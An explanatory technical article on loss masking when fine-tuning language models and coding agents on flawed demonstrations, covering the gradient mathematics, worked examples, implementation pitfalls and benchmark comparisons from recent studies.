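# Loss masking on flawed demonstrations: learning from mistakes and harmful text without imitating them

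## What is loss masking, and why train on flawed demonstrations at all?

In loss masking, a developer marks some tokens (words or pieces of words) in a language model's training text so that the model still reads them but gets no training signal for predicting them. Developers routinely mask text that the model will never have to write, such as a user's question. They can also mask text that the model could well write but shouldn't, such as a wrong answer, a misguided command, an insult, or a trick that games a test. They hope the model will learn from what follows, such as a correction, without learning to produce the masked text itself.

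### Next-token prediction and the masked loss

A language model takes a sequence of tokens and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training compares this prediction with the actual next token, usually by computing the cross-entropy loss. At each position, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual token, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6. The training algorithm uses the gradient of the loss to work out which way to change each of the model's parameters to lower the loss, then changes them slightly. This makes the training text more probable under the model, whatever that text contains.

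Developers first run this procedure on an enormous body of general text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then applies the same loss to a smaller set of demonstrations. For an agent, which is a model that uses tools over many turns, each demonstration is a trajectory, the full record of a run. In a trajectory, the agent's steps (reasoning plus an action, such as a command) alternate with observations (whatever the environment or a tool returns). During SFT, the model predicts each token of this record from the tokens before it, without taking any actions itself, and this includes the parts where the run went wrong.

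Plain SFT has no way to tell those places apart from the rest. If the agent in the demonstration opens the wrong file, SFT makes opening the wrong file more likely. A loss mask lets the developer draw the distinction by giving each token $y_t$ a number $m_t$, either 1 or 0. Han, Di and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Reasoning for Large Language Models*, write the resulting loss as

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} m_t \,\log P_\theta(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

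where $x$ is the problem, $y_{<t}$ stands for all the tokens before position $t$, and $\theta$ for the model's parameters. Where $m_t = 0$, the term for that token vanishes. But $y_{<t}$ still contains every earlier token, masked or not. A flawed token therefore drops out as something to predict and stays in as something to predict from, and the whole method rests on that asymmetry.

Many implementations average the token losses instead of summing them. *TriPhysBench* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2026) divides each trajectory's loss by its number of unmasked tokens and then averages over trajectories. A trajectory with 200 unmasked tokens therefore has the same total weight as one with 5,000, and each of its unmasked tokens has 25 times the weight. Under this scheme, heavy masking keeps a trajectory's total weight the same and concentrates it on the remaining tokens.

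A loss mask determines which tokens count toward the loss, while an attention mask determines which tokens the model can read at each position. Usually, each position can read everything before it and nothing after it. A loss mask doesn't change this. Sun and colleagues make this point about tool replies, which stay visible to the model but don't count toward the loss. If the developer instead deletes the flawed tokens or replaces them with a placeholder, the model can neither imitate them nor read them. With a loss mask, gradients from later tokens still pass back through the masked positions, so the masked tokens can still affect what the model learns.

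The mask applies to the target token, not to the position from which the model predicts it. The technical report *Motif 3* (2026) states that a prediction counts toward the loss only when its target token belongs to an assistant response. The last token of a user's question has a mask of 0, but the model's prediction from that position counts in full because its target is the first token of the answer. Likewise, the model predicts the first word of a correction from the end of an error message.

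### The routine use: prompts and tool outputs

In everyday fine-tuning, whether text is masked depends on who wrote it. *Quality, Not Just Outcome* (2026), a paper on selecting trajectories for coding agents, describes a typical set-up in which the training software computes the loss on the assistant's responses, including tool calls, and masks user messages and tool responses. *WebDancer* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) likewise masks observations when training a web-search agent, to keep external feedback from interfering with learning. It cites earlier work that found this improved performance and robustness.

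Verma gives a more concrete reason in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026), a practitioner's book about training runs that failed. A model that learns to predict tool outputs also learns to write them, so it may make up a reply instead of calling the tool and reading the real one. A web agent might invent page contents, field values and confirmation screens. The training loss still falls smoothly, so the developer sees nothing wrong.

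The case for masking prompts is weaker. A small test, *Impact of prompt masking on LLM agent planning performance*, compared two versions of a planning model, one trained with the prompt masked and one with the loss on the full sequence. The prompts contained earlier tasks and their observations, and the experimenter thought the model might learn something useful by predicting them. The masked version passed 85% of the time and the unmasked version 88%, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.10). Twelve evaluation runs in one simulated environment are limited evidence, but they show that masking text from outside the model is a well-founded convention rather than a strict rule.

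The mask can also fail without anyone noticing. According to Verma, the chat template of the Qwen3.5 models lacks the markers that a common training library uses to find the assistant's text. A developer who switches on assistant-only loss then gets either an error or an all-zero mask. With an all-zero mask, the run proceeds and the loss curve can look plausible, but the model learns nothing. Verma recommends checking before training that the mask is the same length as the text, that it contains some ones, and that one decoded example looks right. Readers of a result about loss masking have to trust that someone made such checks.

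### Masking the model's own kind of output

Masking by authorship is easy because the conversation format shows who wrote what. Flawed demonstrations need a mask based on quality, which is harder to set because the agent writes its mistaken steps in the same format and style as its good ones. These mistakes also resemble what the model will write when it runs on its own. Someone has to decide which steps are bad by checking the final answer, inserting the mistakes deliberately, or using a critic, which is a model that labels the steps of a trajectory.

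Recent methods differ in which text they mask. Han and colleagues sample solutions to mathematics problems and have a teacher model critique and revise those with wrong final answers. They set the mask to 0 on the whole wrong solution and to 1 on the critique and revision. *Reflective Recovery* (2026) takes a partial solution that contains an error, treats all of it as fixed context, and computes the loss only on a resampled continuation that recovers from the error. Both masks are coarse because they also cover the correct lines that a wrong solution usually contains, so the model isn't trained to produce those lines.

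Developers can use a finer mask when they plant the mistakes themselves. In *Searching Videos as Trees* (2026), an agent looks for evidence in a long video by zooming in and out of segments, and the training trajectories include deliberate detours into the wrong segment. The mask removes the loss on the move into the wrong segment but keeps it on the move back out and the shift to the correct segment next to it.

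Developers of large-scale models have also used this practice. According to the technical report *GLM-5* (2026), the model's developers kept erroneous segments in the coding and agent trajectories but masked them in the loss, so that the model could learn error correction "without reinforcing incorrect actions". That is the aim of the method, and whether masking achieves it is an empirical question.

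### Why not train on clean runs only?

A model trained only on flawless runs has no example of what to do after an error, yet most pipelines discard a good part of the trajectories they collect. Errors are likely in long runs even when each step is reliable. If an agent errs independently on 1% of its steps, the chance of at least one error is $1 - 0.99^{50}$, or about 39%, in a run of 50 steps, and 55% in a run of 80. Such lengths are ordinary. One batch of 3,462 coding trajectories in *Quality, Not Just Outcome* had a median of 53 steps.

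Researchers in imitation learning, which trains a controller from an expert's demonstrations, worked out the consequences long before language-model agents existed. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out that standard supervised learning assumes training and test inputs come from the same distribution, whereas an imitator's own actions determine what it sees next. This mismatch is called covariate shift. They proved that the gap between the imitator's performance and the expert's can grow with the square of the task's length.

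Suppose a learner takes $T$ steps and errs with probability $\varepsilon$ per step in situations that the expert visits. The chance that its first error comes at any given step is at most $\varepsilon$. In the worst case, it then gets every remaining step wrong. Summing over every step where the first error could occur gives roughly $\varepsilon T^2/2$ mistakes, within the published bound of $\varepsilon T^2$. With 1% error and 50 steps, that is up to about 13 wrong steps on average, compared with half a wrong step if errors had no after-effects.

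Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation, in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. The learner first trains on the expert's runs. Then it acts for itself and makes its own mistakes, and the expert supplies the right action for every situation it reached. These pairs join the dataset, the learner retrains on everything collected so far, and the cycle repeats. If the learner's error rate is $\varepsilon$ in the situations its own actions lead to, the extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that a single wrong action can add to the total cost when the expert takes over immediately afterwards.

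If an expert can get back on course within a few steps, $u$ is a small constant and the bound grows linearly with the task length $T$. If mistakes are irreparable, $u$ can grow with $T$, and the bound becomes quadratic again. Training on recoveries therefore helps only when recovery is possible. It can teach an agent to open another file after opening the wrong one, but not to restore a database after deleting the only copy.

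The quadratic bound describes a worst case, and in many tasks error grows more slowly. But there is direct evidence that language-model agents drift. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) took two student models trained on the trajectories of a stronger model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and ran all three on ten software-repair problems, 50 times per model. They represented each run's history at each turn numerically and measured the distance between the students' histories and the expert's. The distance dipped until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30 and then kept rising. Ten problems is a small sample, and the distance reflects harmless differences of approach as well as errors, but the students did move away from the expert they had been trained to imitate.

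Models also do not reliably correct themselves unprompted. Han and colleagues examined the long reasoning of four models and found that over 90% of revisions did not change whether the answer was correct.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, applied the older remedy to software engineering. A student model and a teacher model each take some of the turns in a run, and the teacher also records what it would have done at every turn, including the student's. The student learns to predict the teacher's actions, while its own actions stay in the history as context. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters trained this way solved 27.3% and 29.8% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software issues. These scores were 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points above those of the best competing training method. The comparison is between whole training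 recipes, so it does not isolate the value of the flawed context.

Like a DAgger example, a masked flawed demonstration pairs a situation produced by a mistake with a good next action. It takes less work to obtain, because the record already exists and nobody needs to ask an expert about every turn. But its mistakes may not be the ones the learner would make. DAgger collects the learner's own mistakes, whereas a recorded demonstration contains those of whichever model produced it, and planted mistakes are limited to those a developer thought of. Lauffer and colleagues use an intermediate approach in which the student begins the run, the expert takes over at a random turn, and the mask covers everything the student did, including its good steps.

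### A worked example

Take an invented trajectory in which an agent has to fix a crash in some software.

| Part of the trajectory | Content | Loss mask |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Dates without a year crash the program | 0 |
| Step 1 (flawed) | The agent assumes that the parser is in `utils/date.py` and opens that file | 0 |
| Observation 1 | Error: no such file | 0 |
| Step 2 (recovery step) | The agent notes that it guessed the path and searches the code for the parser's name | 1 |
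| Observation 2 | One match, in `core/parsing.py` | 0 |
| Step 3 | The agent opens `core/parsing.py` | 1 |

A mask based only on authorship would differ in one entry, with a 1 on step 1 instead of a 0. With the 0, training does not directly make the model more likely to guess the path. It does make the model more likely to search after a failed guess, because the model predicts step 2 with the guess and the error in its context. Deleting step 1 and its error message would have left the agent apologising for a guess it never made.

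The example also shows how much judgement masking requires. A competent programmer might well try the likeliest path first, since a wrong guess wastes one turn. Only a strict critic would mask step 1.

Masking sets the loss on a mistake to zero, so training pushes the model neither towards the mistake nor away from it, and a model that already tends to guess paths may keep doing so. The flawed text also stays in the context while the model learns to predict what comes after. Evidence that masking prevents imitation is mixed. When Lauffer and colleagues left the student's steps unmasked, it removed nearly all the benefit of training in their larger model but made no difference in the smaller one.

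The other open question is whether a masked flaw still teaches the model anything. When Han and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with masking, its average score over eight benchmarks fell from 43.55 to 39.16. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) then raised it to 48.03. The fine-tuning stage also changed the format and the data, so the mask may not have caused the drop. Still, the result shows that training on many corrected mistakes can leave a model worse at the task, at least temporarily.

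## What happens in the model when a token's loss is set to zero?

Setting a token's loss to zero removes the training signal that would directly make that token more probable in its context. But training on later tokens still changes how the model processes the flawed text, and the weights it updates also affect how likely the model is to generate such text. A masked token's probability can therefore still rise or fall during training.

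### The direct push

The model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. In the worked example, the agent is about to make its first move in fixing the date parser. If it had only three tokens to choose from, "search" with a logit of 2, "open" with 1 and "list" with 0, their probabilities would be 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The flawed token is "open", which begins the agent's wrong guess.

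The gradient of the cross-entropy loss has a simple form here. For each logit, it is the token's probability, minus 1 if that token is the one in the demonstration:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = \text{open}]$$

This gives 0.665 for "search", −0.755 for "open" and 0.090 for "list". Gradient descent multiplies the gradient by a learning rate and subtracts the result from whatever it is training. If the logits themselves are trained with a learning rate of 1, which is unrealistically large but makes the effect easy to see, they become 1.335, 1.755 and −0.090, and the probability of "open" rises to 0.551. *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) starts from the same one-token case.

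A loss mask multiplies all three gradients by zero, so the logits don't change. At the token where the mistake begins, the model therefore gets no direct training toward either "open" or the better move, "search".

The unlikelihood loss replaces $-\log p$ with $-\log(1-p)$, which grows as the flawed token becomes more probable. Its gradient is $p$ on the flawed token's logit and $-p\,p_k/(1-p)$ on every other logit $k$. One step moves the logits to 2.216, 0.755 and 0.029.

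| Loss on "open" | P(search) | P(open) | P(list) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the step | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Ordinary training | 0.362 | 0.551 | 0.087 |
| Loss mask | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |
| Unlikelihood loss | 0.744 | 0.173 | 0.084 |

The unlikelihood loss moves probability from "open" to "search" only because the model already assigned "search" the highest probability among the alternatives. The loss contains no information about which alternative is right. Its gradient also shrinks as the flawed token becomes less likely. Once that token's probability has fallen to 0.01, the gradient on its logit is only 0.01.

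Masking text that was worth imitating can make the model perform worse. In *EKLAV*, Singh, Singh and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to judge whether passages were relevant to a query, using a stronger model's reasoning and verdicts. On the BRIGHT ranking benchmark, the model scored 31.5 when they trained it on both and 30.3 when they masked the reasoning and trained it on the verdict alone. The gap is small and comes from one model, but it suggests that masking a whole solution because one line is wrong may also remove text the model would benefit from learning.

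### How gradients still reach the flawed text

A transformer, the architecture behind current language models, has a vector called the hidden state at each position in the text and updates it through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value from each hidden state. It then compares each position's query with the keys at that position and all earlier ones, and uses the results to compute a weighted mixture of the values at those positions. This process, called attention, is how the agent can use its failed guess when it predicts the "search" that begins step 2.

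During training, gradients follow the same route backwards. If a slightly different key or value at the guess would have made "search" more probable in step 2, the loss on "search" has a nonzero gradient with respect to that key or value. Backpropagation carries this gradient to the hidden state at the guess and to the weights that produced that state.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, separated these effects with a useful device. They imagined that every position $i$ had its own copy of the weights, $\theta_i$, took the gradient for each copy, and added the results, since in reality the copies are one set of weights. With a loss mask included, the sum is

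$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_{i}\,\sum_{j \ge i} m_{j+1}\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\,\ell_j$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss on the prediction made at position $j$. The mask has the index $j+1$ because it applies to the target. When $i = j$, the term trains a position to make its own prediction. When $i < j$, it trains an earlier position to be useful to a later one.

Consider a text of six tokens in which two belong to the task, two are flawed and two form the correction.

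| Position | Token read there | Token predicted | Mask on the target | Gradient on the position's computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Task, first | Task, last | 0 | Through attention, from positions 4 and 5 |
| 2 | Task, last | Flawed, first | 0 | Through attention, from positions 4 and 5 |
| 3 | Flawed, first | Flawed, last | 0 | Through attention, from positions 4 and 5 |
| 4 | Flawed, last | Correction, first | 1 | Direct, and through attention from position 5 |
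| 5 | Correction, first | Correction, last | 1 | Direct |

If the developer masked only the task, the sum would have 14 terms. Masking the flawed tokens as well removes five, including those that would have trained the computation at the task's positions to help predict the mistake. Four of the remaining nine affect the computation at the two flawed tokens.

Position 4 gets a direct gradient even though its token is masked, because the model predicts the first token of the correction at that position. In an agent's trajectory, an error message usually separates the mistake from the recovery, so the direct gradient falls on the end of that message or on the formatting tokens that open the agent's next turn. The gradient then reaches the mistaken step only through attention.

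The gradient also misses part of the computation at a position like number 3. In the last layer, later positions use its key and value, but its query only helps to form an output that feeds a masked prediction, so the query receives zero gradient. *Autoregressive Image Generation with Randomized Parallel Decoding* (2025) includes the algebra for this in an image model, and shows that queries in shallower layers still receive gradients through the keys and values of deeper layers.

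In *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025) based a method for toxic text on this asymmetry. They noted that training adjusts the hidden state of a masked toxic token only to help the model produce acceptable tokens later. The model can thus get better at representing an insult without being directly trained to write one. Because representing and writing text share most of the model's weights, experiments are needed to show whether the model can improve at representing insults without becoming more likely to write them.

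The flawed words stay fixed. Singh and colleagues point out that the model computes representations of the supplied text but does not generate it, so gradients do not pass through any choice of words. A low loss on the correction therefore means that the model can use the recorded mistake. The loss does not reward avoiding the mistake, because the model had no chance to avoid it in that example.

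### How strong is the indirect signal?

Wu and colleagues measured what the indirect terms contribute by training models without them. In this "myopic" training, each position could read earlier hidden states, but its loss could not change how the model computed them. They trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models from scratch on 4.6 million short text sequences. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28, the myopic one 3.40, and one that could not read earlier positions at all 5.33. So the hidden states a small model computes to predict each next word already contain most of what later positions need from them.

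The result was very different on an artificial task where the correct output at some positions was a sum of sines of the ten preceding inputs. A two-layer model could produce this sum only by computing each sine in advance, at a position where it had no immediate use. In one version, the ordinary model's error was 0.003 and the myopic model's was 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. The indirect terms also contributed more in larger models in tests on ordinary text with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters.

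These figures may not carry over directly to loss masking, because every position in the GPT-2 experiment had its own loss. At most masked positions, the indirect gradient is the only training signal, so it may matter more there than the small gap of 0.12 suggests. It could also matter less, because fine-tuning starts from a model that has already been trained on a great deal of flawed text and can represent it.

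The distance between a masked token and the trained tokens after it may also matter. Su, Fang and colleagues (2026) argued in *ACC* that a model learns to represent a masked tool reply mainly in ways that help with the agent's next action, because the signal from the final answer weakens as it passes back through the many turns in between. If the same holds for a flawed step, the recovery immediately after it would have the largest influence on how the model represents the mistake. But the argument leaves out the direct route that attention gives the final answer to any earlier token, which is stronger the more the answer attends to that token. Su and colleagues did raise a model's score on a long-context test from 50.2 to 68.3 by training it to answer from tool replies gathered into one document. That result shows the value of their training data, but it doesn't measure the gradient along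 either route.

### Why a masked token's probability still moves

Even if a developer blocked all gradients through attention, training on the correction would still change weights that the model uses at every position, including the one where it might make the mistake.

The size of this side effect follows from a short calculation. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ on the masked loss changes the parameters by

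$$\Delta\theta = \eta \sum_t m_t\, \nabla_\theta \log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability of token $t$ given everything before it. For a small step, the change in any log-probability is roughly its own gradient multiplied by the change in the parameters, an expansion that *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025) uses to study forgetting. For a flawed token $s$ this gives

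$$\Delta \log p_s \approx \eta \sum_t m_t\, \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log p_s,\ \nabla_\theta \log p_t \big\rangle$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which multiplies two gradients parameter by parameter and adds up the results. It is positive when the parameter changes that would raise one token's probability would also raise the other's.

In ordinary training, the sum includes the flawed token's own term, $\|\nabla_\theta \log p_s\|^2$. This term is a squared length, so it can't be negative, and it either raises the token's probability or leaves it unchanged. Masking removes this term and leaves only the terms from the unmasked tokens, which can be positive or negative. Their sum is zero only if they happen to cancel or if the flawed token's gradient is orthogonal to all the others.

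The three-token example can show this with one extra weight, $w$, which starts at 0 and which the model adds to the logit of "open" in every context. In step 3 of the trajectory, the agent correctly opens `core/parsing.py`, and the token's mask is 1. Suppose the logits there are again 2, 1 and 0, and that training changes only $w$. The gradient on $w$ is −0.755, so one gradient step at a learning rate of 1 raises $w$ to 0.755. This raises the logit of the masked "open" in step 1 from 1 to 1.755 and its probability from 0.245 to 0.408, even though its loss there is set to zero.

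Now suppose that $w$ instead belongs to "search" in every context, and that the agent trains on step 2, where it recovers by searching. If "search" also started at 0.245 in step 2, $w$ again rises to 0.755. At step 1 this lifts "search" and cuts the masked "open" to 0.140. The same demonstration contains both kinds of lesson, and the net effect depends on how much each changes the weights that matter at step 1. (With steps this large the formula is only rough: it predicts changes in log-probability of 0.570 and −0.502, while the actual changes are 0.511 and −0.560.)

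Real models have billions of shared weights, and nobody can work out the sign by hand. The formula does show what to look for. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), following earlier work by Ren and Sutherland, splits the influence of one example on another into three factors:

- how the log-probabilities at the affected position respond to its logits;
- the empirical neural tangent kernel, which measures how far changes to the parameters move the logits in both contexts together;
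- the gradient of the loss on the trained token with respect to its logits.

A trained token that the model already predicts with near certainty has almost no influence, because its loss gradient is close to zero. A surprising token in a similar context can have a large influence. Mistaken steps share their format, commands and much of their wording with the good steps around them, so the gradients of the two probably overlap more than those of unrelated texts.

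The split was first worked out for a model that outputs one label. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends it to whole responses. This is possible because SFT supplies the earlier tokens instead of letting the model generate them, and no position can see later tokens. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) applies a similar formula to the average log-probability of a sequence. Ren and Sutherland also find that the relative influence of one example on others stays roughly stable over fine-tuning. If so, small side effects on a masked token can accumulate over thousands of steps.

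The calculation covers only a single small step and assumes plain gradient descent. Most developers use the Adam optimiser, which scales the step separately for each parameter, so the actual influence is a reweighted version of this inner product and can have the opposite sign.

Side effects of this kind occur in practice. Singh and colleagues trained a model to rank data tables with a loss on the final ranking only, then let it write its own reasoning at test time. They measured how well the tables mentioned in that reasoning predicted the model's top choice, on a scale from 0 to 1. The untrained model scored 0.373. A model trained on rankings with no reasoning in the text scored 0.317, and one that read a teacher's reasoning without any loss on it scored 0.264. Both trained models reasoned differently from the untrained one, although neither had a loss on any reasoning tokens.

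### Masking compared with removal, stop-gradient and unlikelihood

A developer who doesn't want a model to imitate a flawed token can intervene at several places in this machinery.

| Treatment | Loss on the flawed token | Can later tokens read it? | Can later losses change how the model represents it, through attention? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | $-\log p$ | Yes | Yes |
| Loss mask | 0 | Yes | Yes |
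| Loss mask with stop-gradient | 0 | Yes | No |
| Removal | None | No | No |
| Unlikelihood loss | $-\log(1-p)$ | Yes | Yes |

With removal, the model learns to produce the correction after clean text or a placeholder instead of after a mistake. Removal can be incomplete. If the developer deletes the command that opened `utils/date.py` but keeps the error message naming that file, the model can infer most of what happened. If the developer instead keeps the command and blocks the correction from attending to it, information from the command may still reach the correction through the hidden states of the error message, unless the error message is also blocked from attending to the command. Experiments that compare masking with removal test how much seeing the flaw affects the model's behaviour.

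Stop-gradient leaves the forward computation unchanged but blocks part of the backward pass. Wu and colleagues detached the earlier hidden states but then applied the current key and value weights to them, so training could still change how those weights process earlier states. Detaching the computed keys and values instead prevents that too. In both versions, the model can still learn what to do after a mistake through the later positions' queries and subsequent layers. The flawed token's probability can also still change, because those later positions use the same weights. If the correction follows immediately, the last flawed position still gets a direct gradient from predicting the correction's first token. A developer who wants no gradient there would have to mask that token's loss too.

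The unlikelihood loss trains the model against the flaw, so labelling errors do more harm than they do with masking alone. If a critic wrongly masks a good step, the model loses one useful target, but if it wrongly penalises that step, the model learns to avoid it. Wang and colleagues masked both "possibly toxic" and "definitely toxic" sentences, but used the unlikelihood loss only on the definitely toxic ones because penalising the doubtful sentences slightly degraded the model.

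*GRIT* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method for models that read images, reflects a similar judgement. Usually, every token in a correct response gets the same credit, including tokens generated without proper attention to the image. *GRIT* uses attention patterns to flag suspicious tokens in correct responses. It takes the half with the least attention to the image, then flags the half of those whose attention is most scattered. This is about a quarter of the response before exemptions, and many of those tokens must be wrongly flagged. The method removes their credit but applies no gradient in the opposite direction, which is sensible when the labels are this rough.

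Treatments that keep the flaw in the text save little computation, because the model still has to process every masked token so that later tokens can attend to it.

### Implementation faults

The derivation holds only if the zeros fall on the right tokens. Training software usually pairs each position with the next token internally, and Singh and colleagues warn that the mask must be shifted the same way. If a developer forgets to shift it, or shifts it twice, the zeros land one token early or late.

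In the six-token example, a mask that falls one token late covers the last flawed token and the first token of the correction, leaving the first flawed token as an ordinary target. This is worse than a mask that falls one token early, because the first token of a step often determines what kind of action follows. The late mask trains the model on the decision to make the mistake but not on the decision to correct it. The early mask trains the model on the last flawed token, which in an agent's turn may be only a closing marker.

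A shifted mask passes Verma's checks on length and on the presence of ones, so the developer has to decode and read the tokens at both edges of a flawed span. Verma recommends recording each segment's source while building the trajectory instead of trying to recover it from the finished text. The developer can store a quality label the same way.

Chat templates, which turn a conversation into one formatted string, cause subtler problems. Singh and colleagues needed to find where a model's reasoning ended and first searched for the tokens of the closing tag. This failed because a tokenizer may split the same characters differently depending on the surrounding text. They instead found the tag in the decoded text and mapped its character position back to a token. They searched only the assistant's response, since the prompt might mention the same tag. Some templates also inserted an empty reasoning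 block into responses that had none, and the loss mask had to cover that block so the model wouldn't be trained to write empty reasoning.

Normalisation can change an experiment even when the correct tokens are masked. Suppose a trajectory has 1,000 tokens eligible for training and the developer masks 200 flawed ones. If the software divides the summed loss by the remaining 800, each remaining token's weight rises from 1/1,000 to 1/800, an increase of 25%. If it still divides by 1,000, each good token keeps its weight and the trajectory as a whole counts for 20% less. The more tokens are masked, the more weight the first method gives to each one that remains. In the passage-ranking task of Singh and colleagues, only the verdict token has a loss, so it carries the full weight of the example. Masking every token in a trajectory would cause a division by zero unless the software handles that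 case.

Adam largely cancels a change of scale that affects all the data equally, but masking rarely affects all the data equally. Under per-trajectory division, which Sun and colleagues use, the good tokens in a flawed trajectory gain weight relative to those in a clean one. Recovery steps occur only in flawed trajectories, so they get slightly more weight in training. Batching can distort the weights further. If the software averages the loss within each small batch and then averages those averages, a token in a batch with 100 unmasked tokens counts nine times as much as one in a batch with 900.

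Verma describes a related fault in reinforcement learning. With certain settings, one widely used library combines a single value per trajectory with a mask that has one entry per token, which multiplies the training signal by the trajectory's length. A 5,000-token trajectory then has ten times the influence of a 500-token one, and the training curves still look plausible.

The safest design for a masking experiment divides the summed loss by the same fixed number with and without the mask. Otherwise the masked model differs from its comparison in two ways, because masking removes the loss on the mistakes and also gives every other token more weight.

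## Does masking mistaken steps make better software-engineering agents?

Three studies from 2026 compared software-engineering agents trained on the same runs with and without a mask on mistaken steps. The agents trained with the mask usually solved slightly more tasks. The gains ranged from zero to 3.7 percentage points, and chance could explain most of them individually. In one comparison, masking more steps made the agent worse.

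All three studies use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. The agent gets the text of an issue and the code as it stood before the fix, but not the tests. It solves the task only if its change makes the failing tests pass and breaks none of the others. The score is the percentage of tasks solved, so one percentage point is five tasks.

### Masking errors found by a rule

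In *SWE-Lego*, Tao, Chen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on runs from a much larger teacher, Qwen3-Coder-480B. Of the about 18,100 runs they kept, 14,100 produced a code change that passed all the tests. In the other 4,000, the teacher found the right file but failed to fix the bug.

They find mistakes by searching the environment's replies for error messages with a regular expression (a pattern for matching text). When they find an error message, they mask the agent's response that caused the error. This rule takes almost no compute and always gives the same label for the same text.

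The mask exempts errors from reproducing a bug or running test files. Tao and colleagues don't explain why, but the obvious reason is that programmers reproduce a crash before fixing it. In the earlier example of dates without a year, a good agent would write a short script that parses such a date, and the script should fail. The resulting error would look much like one caused by a mistake, so a pattern matcher without the exemption would remove the loss on steps that confirm the bug exists.

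The same paper shows why that would be harmful. Early in training, failure to reproduce the issue accounted for 39% of the 8-billion-parameter model's failures, and this type disappeared after the first pass through the data. The paper is inconsistent about the rule, though, since its introduction lists failing tests among the masked errors.

This kind of rule catches only mistakes that produce an error message. If the agent misreads the issue and edits the wrong function, the edit succeeds without one. This matters most for the 4,000 runs that ended in a bad fix, because the bad fix itself probably stayed in the loss. The mask also had fewer errors to work on because Tao and colleagues had already added software that repaired malformed requests, such as one for line 381 of a 380-line file, and had removed a planning tool that the teacher kept misusing.

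They tested the mask with and without a curriculum that starts with short runs and adds longer ones in two later stages. The scores are percentages of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved.

| Curriculum | Errors masked | 8B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 42.2 | 52.6 |
| Yes | No | 40.2 | 50.4 |
| No | Yes | 41.8 | 51.8 |
| No | No | 39.4 | 48.8 |

With the curriculum, masking added 2.0 points (10 of 500 tasks) to the smaller model's score and 2.2 points (11 tasks) to the larger one's. Without the curriculum, masking added 2.4 points (12 tasks) and 3.0 points (15 tasks), respectively. The two models in each comparison trained on the same runs, so masking is the only intended difference between them. No model was trained with an equal number of randomly chosen steps masked, so it is unclear whether the gains depend on the masked steps being mistakes.

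Tao and colleagues also credit the mask with fewer wrong fixes and fewer failures to find the right code. Their breakdown of failures doesn't establish this, because it follows one model through four passes over the data and doesn't compare masked with unmasked training.

### Masking steps that a critic rejects

A failed run needs a different kind of label, because the step that ruined it may have passed every tool's checks. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026), a paper from the research arm of the software company JetBrains, uses a critic to supply the labels. JetBrains Research explains the reasoning in a 2026 blog post with the same title.

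The runs come from *SWE-smith* (2025), which creates coding tasks by putting bugs into working software and has strong models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt them. Its training method, rejection sampling, keeps only the runs whose final change passes the tests. By JetBrains Research's count, this discarded about 61% of the runs.

JetBrains Research read 20 of the failed runs by hand and judged that at most 24% of the steps went in the wrong direction. The rest explored or navigated the code, or did no harm. Twenty runs is a small sample, and what counts as the "wrong direction" is partly a matter of judgement. But even if the true share were twice as high, rejection sampling would still discard more usable steps than bad ones in these runs.

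The critic reads a whole run in one pass and returns a list of numbered steps, each labelled as good, unnecessary, mistake or recover. The paper has three labels instead of four. Because the critic's input includes the steps that followed, it can identify a mistake that produced no error message. The labelling cost $660, which is little compared with the cost of generating the runs.

JetBrains Research gives a nine-step example. In step 3 the agent opened an unrelated file, which the critic labelled unnecessary. In step 4 it began to change the code before reproducing the bug, which went against its instructions and counted as a mistake. In step 5 it wrote a script to reproduce the bug, but one line was faulty. It corrected that line in step 7, which received the label "recover". Only step 4 gets a mask of 0. Step 5 counts in full because most of the script was right, so the model trains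 on both the faulty line and its correction.

JetBrains Research considered two other treatments. One was to cut the run off at the first mistake, which loses every good step after it. The other was to delete the mistaken steps, which produces a record of events that never happened. Masking avoids both problems. (Reinforcement learning has another option, which is to penalise the failed run as a whole.)

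The student was Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. Each score is an average over seven runs of the benchmark.

| Training data | Runs used in training | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 0 | 7.0% |
| Unresolved only | 5,000 | 27.7% |
| Naive mix of resolved and unresolved | 10,000 | 28.5% |
| Unresolved, mistakes masked | 5,000 | 29.7% |
| Resolved only | 5,000 | 30.9% |
| Resolved, plus unresolved with mistakes masked | 10,000 | 32.2% |

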